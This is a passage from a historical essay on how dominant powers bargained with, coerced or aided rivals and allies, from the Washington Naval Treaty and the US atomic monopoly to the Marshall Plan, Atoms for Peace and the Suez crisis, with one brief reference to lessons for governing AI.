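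The cables may also have misled their American readers about how much the 70% ratio mattered to the Japanese navy. The demand appeared in a cable from the delegates on 16 November, and Markle infers from a speech Kato gave the following spring that they had come up with it in Washington. But Kato told Hughes on 2 December that experts in Tokyo had worked it out some time before, according to minutes in Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936. Maurer also finds that the navy's leaders had settled on 70% before the conference opened. If so, the Americans mistook an established navy position for an opening bid.

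### What Japan got in return

At the same meeting Kato asked for help in justifying the 60% ratio to his people. He suggested that the United States agree not to add to its fortifications or naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and that Japan do the same on several of its islands. Hughes insisted on excluding Hawaii and would consider the rest only as part of a complete settlement. The delegates then spent weeks arguing over which islands belonged to "Japan proper". The final text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), froze fortifications in the Philippines, Guam, the Aleutians, Hong Kong, Formosa, Okinawa and other islands. Britain kept the right to build a base at Singapore.

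The Americans gave up little at the time by agreeing to the freeze, because Hughes did not expect Congress to pay for bases there anyway. In Pell's record, an American admiral remarks that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them. Japan could therefore learn little about American intentions from the concession, but it was still valuable to Japan. Without strong forward bases, an American fleet would struggle to fight near Japan, and Maurer concludes that the treaty gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. A critic in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) went further, calling the argument over the ratio "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real victory.

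Japan also kept the *Mutsu*. The ship was almost finished, and money collected from Japanese schoolchildren had helped pay for it, as the historian George Herring notes in an extract in Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020). To balance it, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, and both scrapped older ships in exchange.

The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It was to run until at least the end of 1936.

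### American leverage or shared exhaustion?

Some historians doubt that American bargaining achieved much. Bruce Berkowitz argued in his arms control study, *Calculated Risks*, that domestic politics would have ruled out heavy spending on battleships anyway, so the treaty may have been irrelevant. Maurer replies in his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer that Lloyd George twice tried and failed to reach a naval agreement with the Americans in 1919. By 1921 his government was resigned to building at least eight new capital ships and perhaps twelve. British and Japanese naval leaders expected any treaty to allow all three countries some further building, much as the missile agreements of the 1970s did. Hughes proposed far deeper cuts than they had planned for.

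Maurer's argument is stronger, although nobody can know what Congress would have done. Exhaustion explains why all three governments wanted relief, but not why Japan settled for 60%. The three were also not equally exhausted. Britain was in debt to the United States and Japan had a much smaller economy, so part of what looks like shared weakness was American leverage. But American wealth was not enough by itself, since Britain would not accept equality in 1919, when the United States had the same building programme.

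The case supports negotiating from strength, but it offers little evidence that a leader should finish building its advantage first. The American navy's General Board wanted to complete the whole 1916 programme under any agreement. Britain was preparing to respond with new ships, so this would probably have led to a treaty with higher limits. Hughes did better by offering to give up the ships while they were unfinished and his rivals still feared them.

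### How the limits ended

Hughes had also proposed limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France, which had accepted a small battle fleet, refused these limits, and the final treaty set only a maximum size for cruisers, 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Japan and France built cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller battle fleets. Before a further conference at Geneva in 1927, the Americans planned to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to smaller ships and to oppose a larger share for Japan, according to *American Proposals*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. The conference failed because Britain wanted more cruisers than the United States, to protect a worldwide empire, and the Americans insisted on equality.

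A conference in London in 1930 agreed limits on cruisers, but Japan's demand for a better ratio took nearly two months to settle, according to Aberystwyth University's introduction to Japanese telegrams read by British codebreakers. Japan's prime minister accepted the result over the objections of his naval staff. France and Italy refused to join the agreement. In 1931 Japanese troops began to seize Manchuria. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of new naval talks after the other powers refused it equality. The Washington limits lapsed at the end of that year.

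The weaker country left the bargain, although the commitment problem suggests that the stronger one would be the one to break it. The United States had not built up to its limits, and Hughes blamed that failure for the trouble at later conferences.

Resentment of the ratio was visible from the start. In December 1921 the Tokyo newspaper Asahi attacked the delegates for not insisting on 70%, according to a report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Kato had warned Hughes that the concession would "rankle". But the Japanese government had also stirred up this resentment itself. It had guided newspapers to support 70% to strengthen its delegates' bargaining position, and then cabled Washington that it could not control public opinion for much longer. The American codebreaking probably increased the resentment after Yardley revealed in a 1931 book that Japan's cables had been read. The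 historian David Kahn found that people in Japan then treated American naval officers studying the language there with new suspicion.

The ratio gave the treaty's opponents in Japan a grievance and a simple demand, equality. It is a much weaker explanation for the invasion of Manchuria, which began on land and followed from older Japanese aims in China. Ernest May, in his foreword to the Goldstein and Maurer collection, gives more weight to the Depression, because the settlements of the 1920s had all depended on the American economy. Not every Japanese leader thought Japan had lost. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Japan and the World* (1922), Kato told the cabinet in March 1922 that the American proposal would be remembered as the "most statesmanlike coup ever made by any nation".

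Keeping the treaty disadvantaged the countries that valued it most. Goldstein and Maurer argue that it slowed British and American rearmament in the 1930s. When Britain suggested in 1936 that the three powers keep the freeze on Pacific fortifications, American officials were unwilling. In the discussion Pell recorded, Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the recent naval talks, recalled that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in return for a promise of political stability, which it had not received.

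## The American atomic monopoly of 1945–49

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs, which no other country had until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. By contrast, all the signatories of the Washington treaty had known how to build the ships it limited. During its four-year monopoly, the American government offered to put atomic energy under international control and heard repeated proposals to attack the Soviet Union before it built a bomb of its own. It also stopped sharing atomic knowledge with Britain, which had helped to build the American bomb.

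### A monopoly of very few bombs

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons, but it had few of them, as the yearly counts in Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States* show.

| Year | American atomic bombs | Combined power, in thousands of tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 |

The bombs were also hard to use. Until mid-1948 only the B-29 bomber could carry them, and the air force had 30 to 35 suitable aircraft, all in one group at Roswell, New Mexico. These planes could not reach the Soviet Union from American soil, so they needed bases abroad. In 1948 a team of 39 people took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, late that year and ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit the target.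 In half of the 303 runs, the bomb would have landed more than 10,100 feet (nearly two miles) from the target, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy it.

Hardly anyone in Washington knew how small the stockpile was. President Harry Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the figure in 1947, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). In January 1946, military planners assumed they could use 196 bombs, but the country had about seven, and it still had fewer than 196 in 1949.

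The Soviet Union had much stronger ground forces in Europe than the Western allies. It had about 175 divisions and could raise that to 320 within thirty days of mobilizing, while the British estimated in March 1949 that the Western allies could field only ten. According to a policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948, the Red Army would need about six months to overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo. Some analysts thought it would need only two months.

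American war plans therefore assumed a long war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) traces them from Pincher, drafted in 1946, to Broiler and Crankshaft in the next two years. Under Pincher, bombers based in Britain, Egypt and India would wreck Soviet industry while the navy blockaded Soviet shipping and the United States mobilized an army to invade. Planners hoped that the bombing might make an invasion unnecessary. In 1949, however, the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will and might even strengthen it.

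### How long Americans expected to be alone

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. That was almost exactly right, but few officials kept to that estimate. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the bomb during the war, gave three different forecasts for a Soviet bomb in the autumn of 1945. In the last, he said the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years. In September 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 the most likely date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about ten months before that earliest date.

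Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the people with the most secret information tended to make the worst forecasts. Groves knew that a trust he controlled had secured 97% of the world's known uranium, but not that the metal was fairly common, because few people had ever had a reason to look for it. He also judged the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal conditions, and did not allow for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice an already poor population to the project. Other forecasters predicted in 1945, in 1947 and again in 1949 that the monopoly would end in five years, and there was never a year in which most officials believed it was about to end.

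### The offer of international control

In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare an American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee led by his deputy Dean Acheson and by David Lilienthal, who had run the government's power company in the Tennessee Valley. Its technical advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the work, and the committee finished its report in March 1946.

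The advisers did not believe that inspectors alone could keep watch on national atomic programmes. They proposed that a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all the world's uranium mines and refineries and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Governments could still run power stations, on fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless in weapons. (Denaturing does not work, and other scientists criticized the idea at the time.) The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, no country would be far ahead. This addressed the commitment problem by reducing what any country could gain from breaking the agreement.

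Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed several of them. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
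|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | UN authority owns them | Private firms keep them, under licence or inspection | No international control |
| Violators | No immediate penalty | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly atomic attack | Each state's own courts and laws |
| Security Council veto | Left alone | Abolished on atomic matters | Kept |
| First step | Exchange of information, in stages | Survey of Soviet resources | Treaty banning the bomb |
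| American bombs | Handed over last | Handed over last | Destroyed within three months |

The row on violators marks a change of philosophy. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that Oppenheimer's group meant enforcement to rest on openness and cooperation. Their plan therefore depended on Soviet goodwill, which Baruch did not want to rely on.

But the order of the steps mattered more than the penalties, because it determined which side would have to trust the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its resources at the start, and the United States would give up little until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could have learned a great deal from the survey and then stopped, having conceded almost nothing. Truman's own commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same objection. He argued that Moscow had only two cards, American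 ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans should be free to make bombs through most of the process.

The survey would also have had military value. American planners had great difficulty choosing targets because they knew little about where Soviet industry was, and an honest survey would have given them the locations. A Soviet official could reasonably have seen it as preparation for an attack.

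Gromyko's plan put all the risk on the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, with no inspectors to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" on those terms, according to an encyclopedia article in American Foreign Relations.

Baruch then spent much of his effort trying to remove the Security Council veto over punishing violators, although the veto hardly mattered. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Council approved. By then Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for his plan and none against, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not be carried out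 without Soviet participation.

Zaidi and Dafoe find that the US administration had given up hope of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and, like the Soviet side, kept negotiating for propaganda. Stalin had committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" to control atomic weapons, which is a fair description of the work of Oppenheimer's group but not of the later negotiations.

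Zaidi and Dafoe study the episode for lessons about governing AI and doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and neither government was willing to accept the danger during the transition. They admit that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. They also think atomic facilities were probably easier to monitor than AI development would be, which makes the failure more discouraging.

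### Bargaining with a monopoly

Scholars at Yale anticipated much of this in *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), which they circulated in draft in February 1946, four months before Baruch spoke. William Fox wrote the chapter on international control, and Arnold Wolfers wrote the one on relations with the Soviet Union.

Fox thought the monopoly might actually weaken the United States in negotiations. He argued that other countries were fairly safe as long as the only bombs belonged to a war-weary country with no wish to attack anyone. A treaty that let the Americans keep their stockpile and forbade everyone else to build one would therefore give those countries nothing they did not already have. They might also lose by signing, because nobody knew who would govern the United States later, and a stockpile in other hands might deter a less scrupulous president. To get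 limits on others, the United States would have to reduce its own stockpile, share it or hand it over, and possibly destroy the factories as well.

Wolfers explained why Washington could not safely disarm early. The United States could scrap its bombs, but people would still know how to make them. If the Soviet Union then cheated, it would become the only country with the weapon, which would make cheating almost irresistible. Early disarmament was the only concession that might have interested Moscow, but it was also the most dangerous one for the United States.

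Having the bomb thus did not put the United States in a strong position to negotiate over the bomb itself, because without an agreement the Soviet Union would be free to finish its own weapon and end the American monopoly. In 1921, Kato had feared that Japan would fall further behind without a treaty, whereas Stalin expected to catch up. Hughes had also offered to scrap American ships immediately, while Baruch offered to give up American bombs last.

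Soviet leaders did not feel safe, so one of Fox's premises was wrong. Gromyko recalled that the Soviet general staff "had their heads in their hands" at the thought of even 10 or 15 American bombs, about as many as existed in 1947. A government that frightened might have made large concessions in return for American disarmament. But Stalin would not have to trust anyone if he had his own bomb, and he told his scientists to build one because it would "remove the great danger from us".

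Threats worked no better than offers. Wolfers observed that the United States would not use atomic bombs for the sake of democracy in Eastern Europe, and that Soviet leaders knew it. At a reception in London in September 1945, Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that unless he stopped stalling, "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Molotov joked about the bomb in return. Avey writes that he was also deliberately stubborn in the negotiations to show that the weapon did not intimidate him.

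### The case for attacking first

Some people thought that if the monopoly could not secure an agreement and would soon end, the United States should use it. This was the logic of preventive war, since the United States was ahead but expected its advantage to shrink.

Zaidi and Dafoe name several air force generals who held this view, including LeMay, Henry Arnold and Carl Spaatz. The political writer James Burnham favoured air strikes if subversion failed to bring down the Soviet government. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that America bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants if Moscow rejected an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist, supported an attack. One listener recalled him arguing in a speech that the two powers would certainly fight sooner or later, that a war in which both had the bomb would be infinitely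 worse than either world war, and that America should therefore attack while only it had the bomb.

Officers made a related argument in official papers. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, in the Pacific, urged Americans to revise their "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression", so that the armed forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs bracketed those paragraphs when they sent the report to the White House, because so large a change was for the president to decide. Gentile calls this preventive war, but some of it was closer to pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who is about to attack. An officer could support pre-emption without wanting a war merely to stop a rival from growing stronger.

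Truman rejected the idea of a preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. When General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended one in a 1950 interview, the air force chief of staff removed him from his post.

Truman's word is weak evidence that morality decided the matter, because he wrote his memoirs later and had already ordered the destruction of two cities. In 1948 he told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to use the bomb again, but would if it became necessary. The language of the people who disagreed with him is better evidence. Anderson, writing about the air war against Japan, had called the destruction of a force that an enemy was building "defensive action and not aggression". The Bikini board wanted a new definition of aggression, and Gentile finds that leaders who favoured preventive war were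 often cryptic about it. They would have had little reason to choose their words so carefully if their colleagues and the public had seen nothing wrong with striking first.

The United States' limited military means are enough to explain why it did not attack the Soviet Union before 1948. The air force had 13 bombs and little idea where the Soviet atomic plants were, so it could not have counted on stopping the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe think that even a limited strike would probably have led to a general war. They roughly estimate that the Red Army would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year, and that millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands, if not millions, of people in allied countries would have died. This explanation is somewhat weaker for 1949, when the stockpile had grown to 170 bombs, but Western Europe was still exposed to the Red Army.

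War-weariness helped keep the American military weak. According to figures in American Foreign Relations, the army discharged over three-quarters of its eight million soldiers within nine months, because the public wanted them home and Congress wanted to spend less. A president who planned to fight the Soviet Union would first have had to persuade voters to accept a larger army and higher military spending.

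American officials thought it was safe to wait because they expected the monopoly to last longer. The planners behind Pincher assumed that the United States would probably be the only country with atomic weapons until 1956, and many officials were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Preventive war became a respectable subject only after the monopoly had ended. In February 1950 *Newsweek* reported that some members of Congress were beginning to discuss the idea, which had been almost taboo, and public support grew after that. The Korean War, which began in June, no doubt contributed. But the timing suggests that Americans seriously considered using their advantage only after learning that they had lost it. If the CIA had correctly forecast the Soviet test in 1948, the last year of the monopoly might have been considerably more dangerous.

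Before the Soviet test, military weakness and misplaced confidence probably did most to prevent an American attack, while moral objections kept the idea out of mainstream politics. After the test, Truman had more bombs and a more willing public, but he still refused to attack. By then he also had to consider Soviet bombs, so principle alone cannot explain his refusal.

### Berlin, and what the bomb could not do

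Wolfers wrote in 1946 that the monopoly had put the world's cities "at the mercy of our peaceful intentions". If he was right, the United States could have dominated every other country but chose not to. The opposing view is that a few dozen bombs could never have made the Soviet Union obey. The best evidence comes from Berlin, where the two countries' forces confronted each other directly for the first time.

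In June 1948 the Western powers were organizing a West German state and announced a new currency for their occupation zones. Stalin saw this as a serious threat to Soviet security. On 24 June Soviet forces cut the last land and water routes to the Western-held parts of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone, and the Western powers began to supply the city by air. The American atomic monopoly had not deterred Stalin from a direct challenge.

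Avey argues that the atomic monopoly did affect how far Stalin was prepared to go in the Berlin blockade. Soviet pilots seldom interfered with the airlift, and Soviet officials kept working with Western colleagues at the centre that managed Berlin's air traffic. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has pointed out that the Soviets did not even jam Western radars, a non-violent measure that could have greatly harmed the airlift. Legal trade in food and coal continued between western Berlin and the Soviet zone. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade without having stopped the creation of West Germany.

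Avey concedes there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed the bomb in these decisions. Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war, including the devastation of the last one. Still, Soviet leaders clearly took the bomb seriously. In public Stalin said that atomic bombs were meant to frighten "those with weak nerves", but in private he worried that a few of them could destroy Moscow. On 30 June 1948, six days into the blockade, his government approved new air defences, with Moscow as the priority. American B-29s reached Britain only in July and were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, as Moscow probably knew. The deployment made no visible difference to Soviet behaviour, which had been careful from the start.

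The historian David Holloway, whom Avey quotes, concludes that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force, but also less willing to compromise, for fear of seeming weak. Its restraint was visible over Berlin, and its reluctance to compromise in the talks on atomic control. One crisis cannot settle how well nuclear superiority helps a state coerce others, and political scientists have also studied the question statistically.

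Wolfers doubted that atomic threats could achieve anything lasting. He thought the Soviet Union might join a world government under American threat, but that it would never let foreign troops take control of its territory and could resume building a bomb after joining. If the Americans conquered the country instead, they would have to hold down a vast and embittered population, a task he believed only a fascist government would want.

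"Restraint" is only partly the right word for American policy towards Moscow, because the United States could not have controlled the Soviet Union for long. Truman could have burned a number of Soviet cities, though Western Europe would have suffered terribly, and he deserves some credit for not doing so. His choice is a poor guide to how a leader would behave if they could win with few losses to their own side.

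### Britain loses its share

The United States had much more power over Britain. The British had started the first concerted bomb programme, and during the war they moved their experts into the Manhattan Project as junior partners. At Quebec in 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that neither country would use atomic weapons without the other's consent. They also arranged to split the rich uranium ore of the Belgian Congo equally. Few people in Washington knew of the wartime promise to cooperate, and Truman ignored it when he learned of it.

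In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. Congress had argued mainly about whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home, but the act also barred the government from sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain. Legislators had some reason to worry about leaks, because a Soviet spy ring had come to light early that year. The British team had included a spy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, but he did not confess until 1950, so his case cannot have influenced the law.

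By mid-1947 American officials wanted more than half of the Congo's ore, which they needed to enlarge the stockpile, and they no longer wanted to ask London before using the bomb. In December 1947 Britain agreed to the larger American share and gave up its right to be consulted, in exchange for a promise of technical help with peaceful uses of atomic energy, according to American Foreign Relations. Seven months later American B-29s arrived at British bases. American war plans relied on such bases for the attack on the Soviet Union, and American planners expected Soviet aircraft and missiles to bombard Britain in return.

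British ministers probably agreed because they had no means of refusing, and if so, this was a mild form of domination. Fear of retaliation was a reason for caution towards Moscow but not towards London. Britain could lose out without anyone being cruel, because members of Congress wanted to keep a secret, military planners wanted ore, and few of them had any reason to think about what Roosevelt had promised.

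The United States later shared civil nuclear technology more generously, through the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s. The 1946 act did not stop Britain from getting the bomb. The British government revived its own project and tested a weapon in October 1952.

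## American aid and technology for allies after 1945

In 1947 American officials were preparing to give Western Europe billions of dollars in aid, and the prospect of that money helped them end Britain's say over the atomic bomb. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told the State Department he would oppose further aid to Britain unless it gave up that say. Congress approved the aid, known as the Marshall Plan, in April 1948.

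### Why a winner might tie its own hands

Ikenberry argues that a state as strong as the United States would give so much away and accept rules so that other states willingly support the order it builds. He calls the power a country gains by winning a major war a windfall, and thinks the winner can use it to dominate, to withdraw and leave the others to their disputes, or to build such an order. To win their support, it has to calm weaker states' fears that it will bully or desert them. It does this by joining institutions that limit its own power, a policy he calls strategic restraint.

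| | Gives up | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | Some freedom to use its power as it likes, and gains it could take now | Acceptance of rules it favours, which may outlast its lead, for less than it would cost to force others to obey |
| Weaker states | The chance to wait for a better deal once the leader declines | Less risk of domination or desertion, and some say in decisions |

Ikenberry compares the postwar order to a constitution. A party can accept losing an election because the winner's power is limited and temporary. Similarly, institutions that "limit the returns to power" make it less dangerous to live beside a much stronger state. He expects these institutional ties to hold best between democracies. If he is right, the commitment problem is easier to manage, because weaker states don't have to trust the leader's good nature if the leader would lose a lot by breaking the rules.

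Britain made modest use of international institutions after 1815. The United States went much further between 1944 and 1951, when it led the founding of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO, its military alliance with Western Europe and Canada.

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but doubts that institutions such as NATO effectively limit a hegemon. The National Interest's *Pushing Restraint* calls one of Ikenberry's main claims unexceptionable and asks, "does it say very much?" Roland (2003), in a friendlier review, notes that Ikenberry concentrates on "non-predator" states, which wanted more from war than power and territory. That choice makes the theory harder to test, since such states may have founded institutions because they were already moderate, in which case the institutions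 did little to restrain them. Ikenberry himself says that the United States tried to lock others in while leaving itself as free as possible. Supporting the theory therefore requires cases in which the rules stopped Washington from doing something it wanted to do.

### What the Marshall Plan gave and asked

Secretary of State George Marshall proposed what became the Marshall Plan in a speech at Harvard in June 1947, when Western Europe was running out of the dollars it needed to buy American food, fuel and machinery. Over about four years the United States provided some $13 billion, mostly as grants, to Britain, France, Italy, West Germany and a dozen smaller countries. This cost a little over 1% of American output a year.

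The aid let the United States supervise some of the recipients' spending. When a French farmer bought an American tractor, he paid in francs, and the American government paid the manufacturer in dollars. The francs went into a special account that the French government could spend only with American approval. The United States kept 5% of the money in these accounts for its own use. Recipients also promised to balance their budgets, stabilize their currencies and lower barriers to trade with one another.

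The economists Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen calculated in the early 1990s that American aid was too small to explain Europe's recovery through investment alone. They thought it did more good by strengthening politicians who wanted to end wartime controls and restore markets. On that view, the conditions attached to the aid were part of its benefit, at least for governments that already favored these changes. The large communist parties of France and Italy fought the conditions bitterly.

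Other conditions on Marshall Plan aid served American foreign policy more directly. Congress told the plan's administrators to withhold supplies that a recipient would use to make goods for the Soviet bloc if the United States would not sell those goods there itself. In December 1948, when Dutch troops attacked the new Indonesian republic, the United States suspended the aid meant for the Dutch East Indies. It then told the Dutch that Congress might also cut off aid to the Netherlands. The Dutch recognized Indonesia's independence a year later.

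Marshall's offer formally included the Soviet Union and its allies. Molotov came to Paris in late June 1947 and proposed that each country send the Americans its own list of needs. Britain and France insisted on a joint programme, for which every government would have to disclose its resources. Molotov walked out on 2 July. Czechoslovakia accepted an invitation to the next conference, then withdrew after Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow.

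George Kennan, the head of Marshall's planning staff, had advised setting terms that would make the Soviet satellites either loosen their economic ties to Moscow or stay out of the program. As with the Baruch Plan, Moscow would have had to disclose information before it received anything. Washington risked little by offering aid because it expected Stalin to refuse, and Congress would probably not have paid for Soviet recovery anyway. The offer was therefore weak evidence of American goodwill towards Moscow, although the Czechoslovak government evidently thought it worth accepting.

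### Machines, managers and a retracted study

The Marshall Plan also transferred technology. American officials arranged for European managers, engineers and trade unionists to tour American factories, and helped European firms buy American machines. The United States was paying to show potential competitors how its factories worked, whereas eighteenth-century Britain had fined people for recruiting its mechanics to work abroad.

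*The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019), a much-cited study of Italian firms, presented evidence that this help had lasting effects. The American Economic Review retracted the study in December 2026.

Giorcelli's study compared Italian firms that received American help with firms that had applied but were left out. Ansell (2026), in *Performing the Social Sciences*, explains that the second group was excluded allegedly because American budget cuts had limited the programme to five provinces. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the excluded firms would show how the others would have done without help. Giorcelli reported that 1,275 managers travelled to the United States, and that the firms that sent them performed better for at least fifteen years. Firms that received new machines also improved, but their gains levelled off.

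In a comment with the same title, the economic historian Davide Cantoni (2026) found no evidence that the programme was limited to particular provinces, which the comparison depends on. He also could not locate the archival records on the firms, and he thinks about 360 managers is a more likely figure. The journal then hired a font specialist to examine ten document images Giorcelli had supplied. According to Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article* (2026), the specialist found text from the digital era in nine of them. Giorcelli contests the retraction.

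The study's numbers cannot now support any claim about American aid. The visits may still have helped Italian firms, as many of the organisers believed, but their belief is weak evidence.

### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other bomb material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and power stations. Two days later he wrote in his diary that the United States could contribute two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. The proposal was generous, but it would also have reduced Soviet military strength more than American, because the Soviet Union had a smaller stock.

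The United States gave most of its nuclear help directly to other governments rather than through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957 and never became a large bank of nuclear fuel. After Congress relaxed the 1946 secrecy law, the United States signed agreements with about forty countries by the end of the 1950s. It trained their scientists and offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000. In return, recipients promised not to use the help for weapons and accepted safeguards, a system of records and inspections meant to reveal whether anyone had diverted nuclear material.

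In 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the Atoms for Peace plan would spread the means of making bombs. Gerard Smith, Dulles's adviser on atomic affairs, later recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was right.

India was the clearest example of peaceful nuclear aid being used to make an explosive. Canada supplied a research reactor, CIRUS, under a 1956 agreement, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. India promised both suppliers to use the reactor and heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but neither insisted on proper inspections. American programmes also trained Indian scientists, some in separating plutonium from used fuel. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation,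 and the main exporting countries began meeting to agree on stricter rules for sales.

In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined whether India's case was typical, using more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced military threats. Even training and research reactors, which suppliers usually thought harmless, raised the risk.

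Critics replied in the same journal, *International Security*. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civil help, so the aid may be a result of its weapons ambitions rather than their cause. "Help" also covers very different things. Matthew Kroenig attributes the danger to sensitive assistance, such as plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and finds that ordinary civil aid has little effect. In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that such programmes attract foreign scrutiny and give a country more to lose if its suppliers impose sanctions.

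They probably disagree partly because they counted different things. A power station may need foreign fuel and parts for decades, so its owner has to stay on good terms with the suppliers. A research reactor and a team of trained chemists need much less from abroad, and India used those for its device. India also had strong reasons to want a bomb, having lost a war to China in 1962 and seen China test one in 1964. Foreign help probably made India's test earlier and cheaper, but India might well have eventually tested a bomb without it.

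By helping South Korea build a nuclear industry, the United States gained leverage that it later used to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s the South Korean government was secretly working towards a bomb and arranged to buy a plant from France that could separate plutonium. American officials threatened to block the financing of South Korea's next power reactor and warned that the wider alliance would suffer. Seoul cancelled the purchase in 1976.

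### Coercing an ally over Suez

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed to attack Egypt and did not tell President Eisenhower. Israel invaded on 29 October, and British and French troops landed a week later. Eisenhower wanted the invading forces to withdraw.

During the Suez crisis of 1956, Eisenhower could put pressure on Britain through the pound. Investors were selling sterling, and the Bank of England was spending its gold and dollars to support the exchange rate. It lost $84 million in October and $279 million in November. Britain would normally have borrowed from the IMF, but the United States refused to support a loan until Britain agreed to withdraw from Egypt. The United States also held back a plan to ship emergency oil to Europe, although the fighting had blocked the Suez Canal.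 Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and announced in early December that its troops would leave. A week later the IMF approved $1.3 billion for Britain. France was harder to pressure because it had arranged an IMF credit in October, before the attack, but it could not continue the operation alone.

This was domination, even though it ended an attack on a weaker country. It also gives some support to Schweller's doubts, because Washington used the IMF, one of the institutions that supposedly limited American power, to coerce its closest ally. Ikenberry's defenders can answer that the United States was holding Britain to the UN Charter, which both had signed, and that the General Assembly had voted 64 to 5 for a ceasefire. Washington did accept some harm to its own interests by siding against two allies, but the rules had not stopped it from doing anything it wanted.

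### Overthrowing a government in Guatemala

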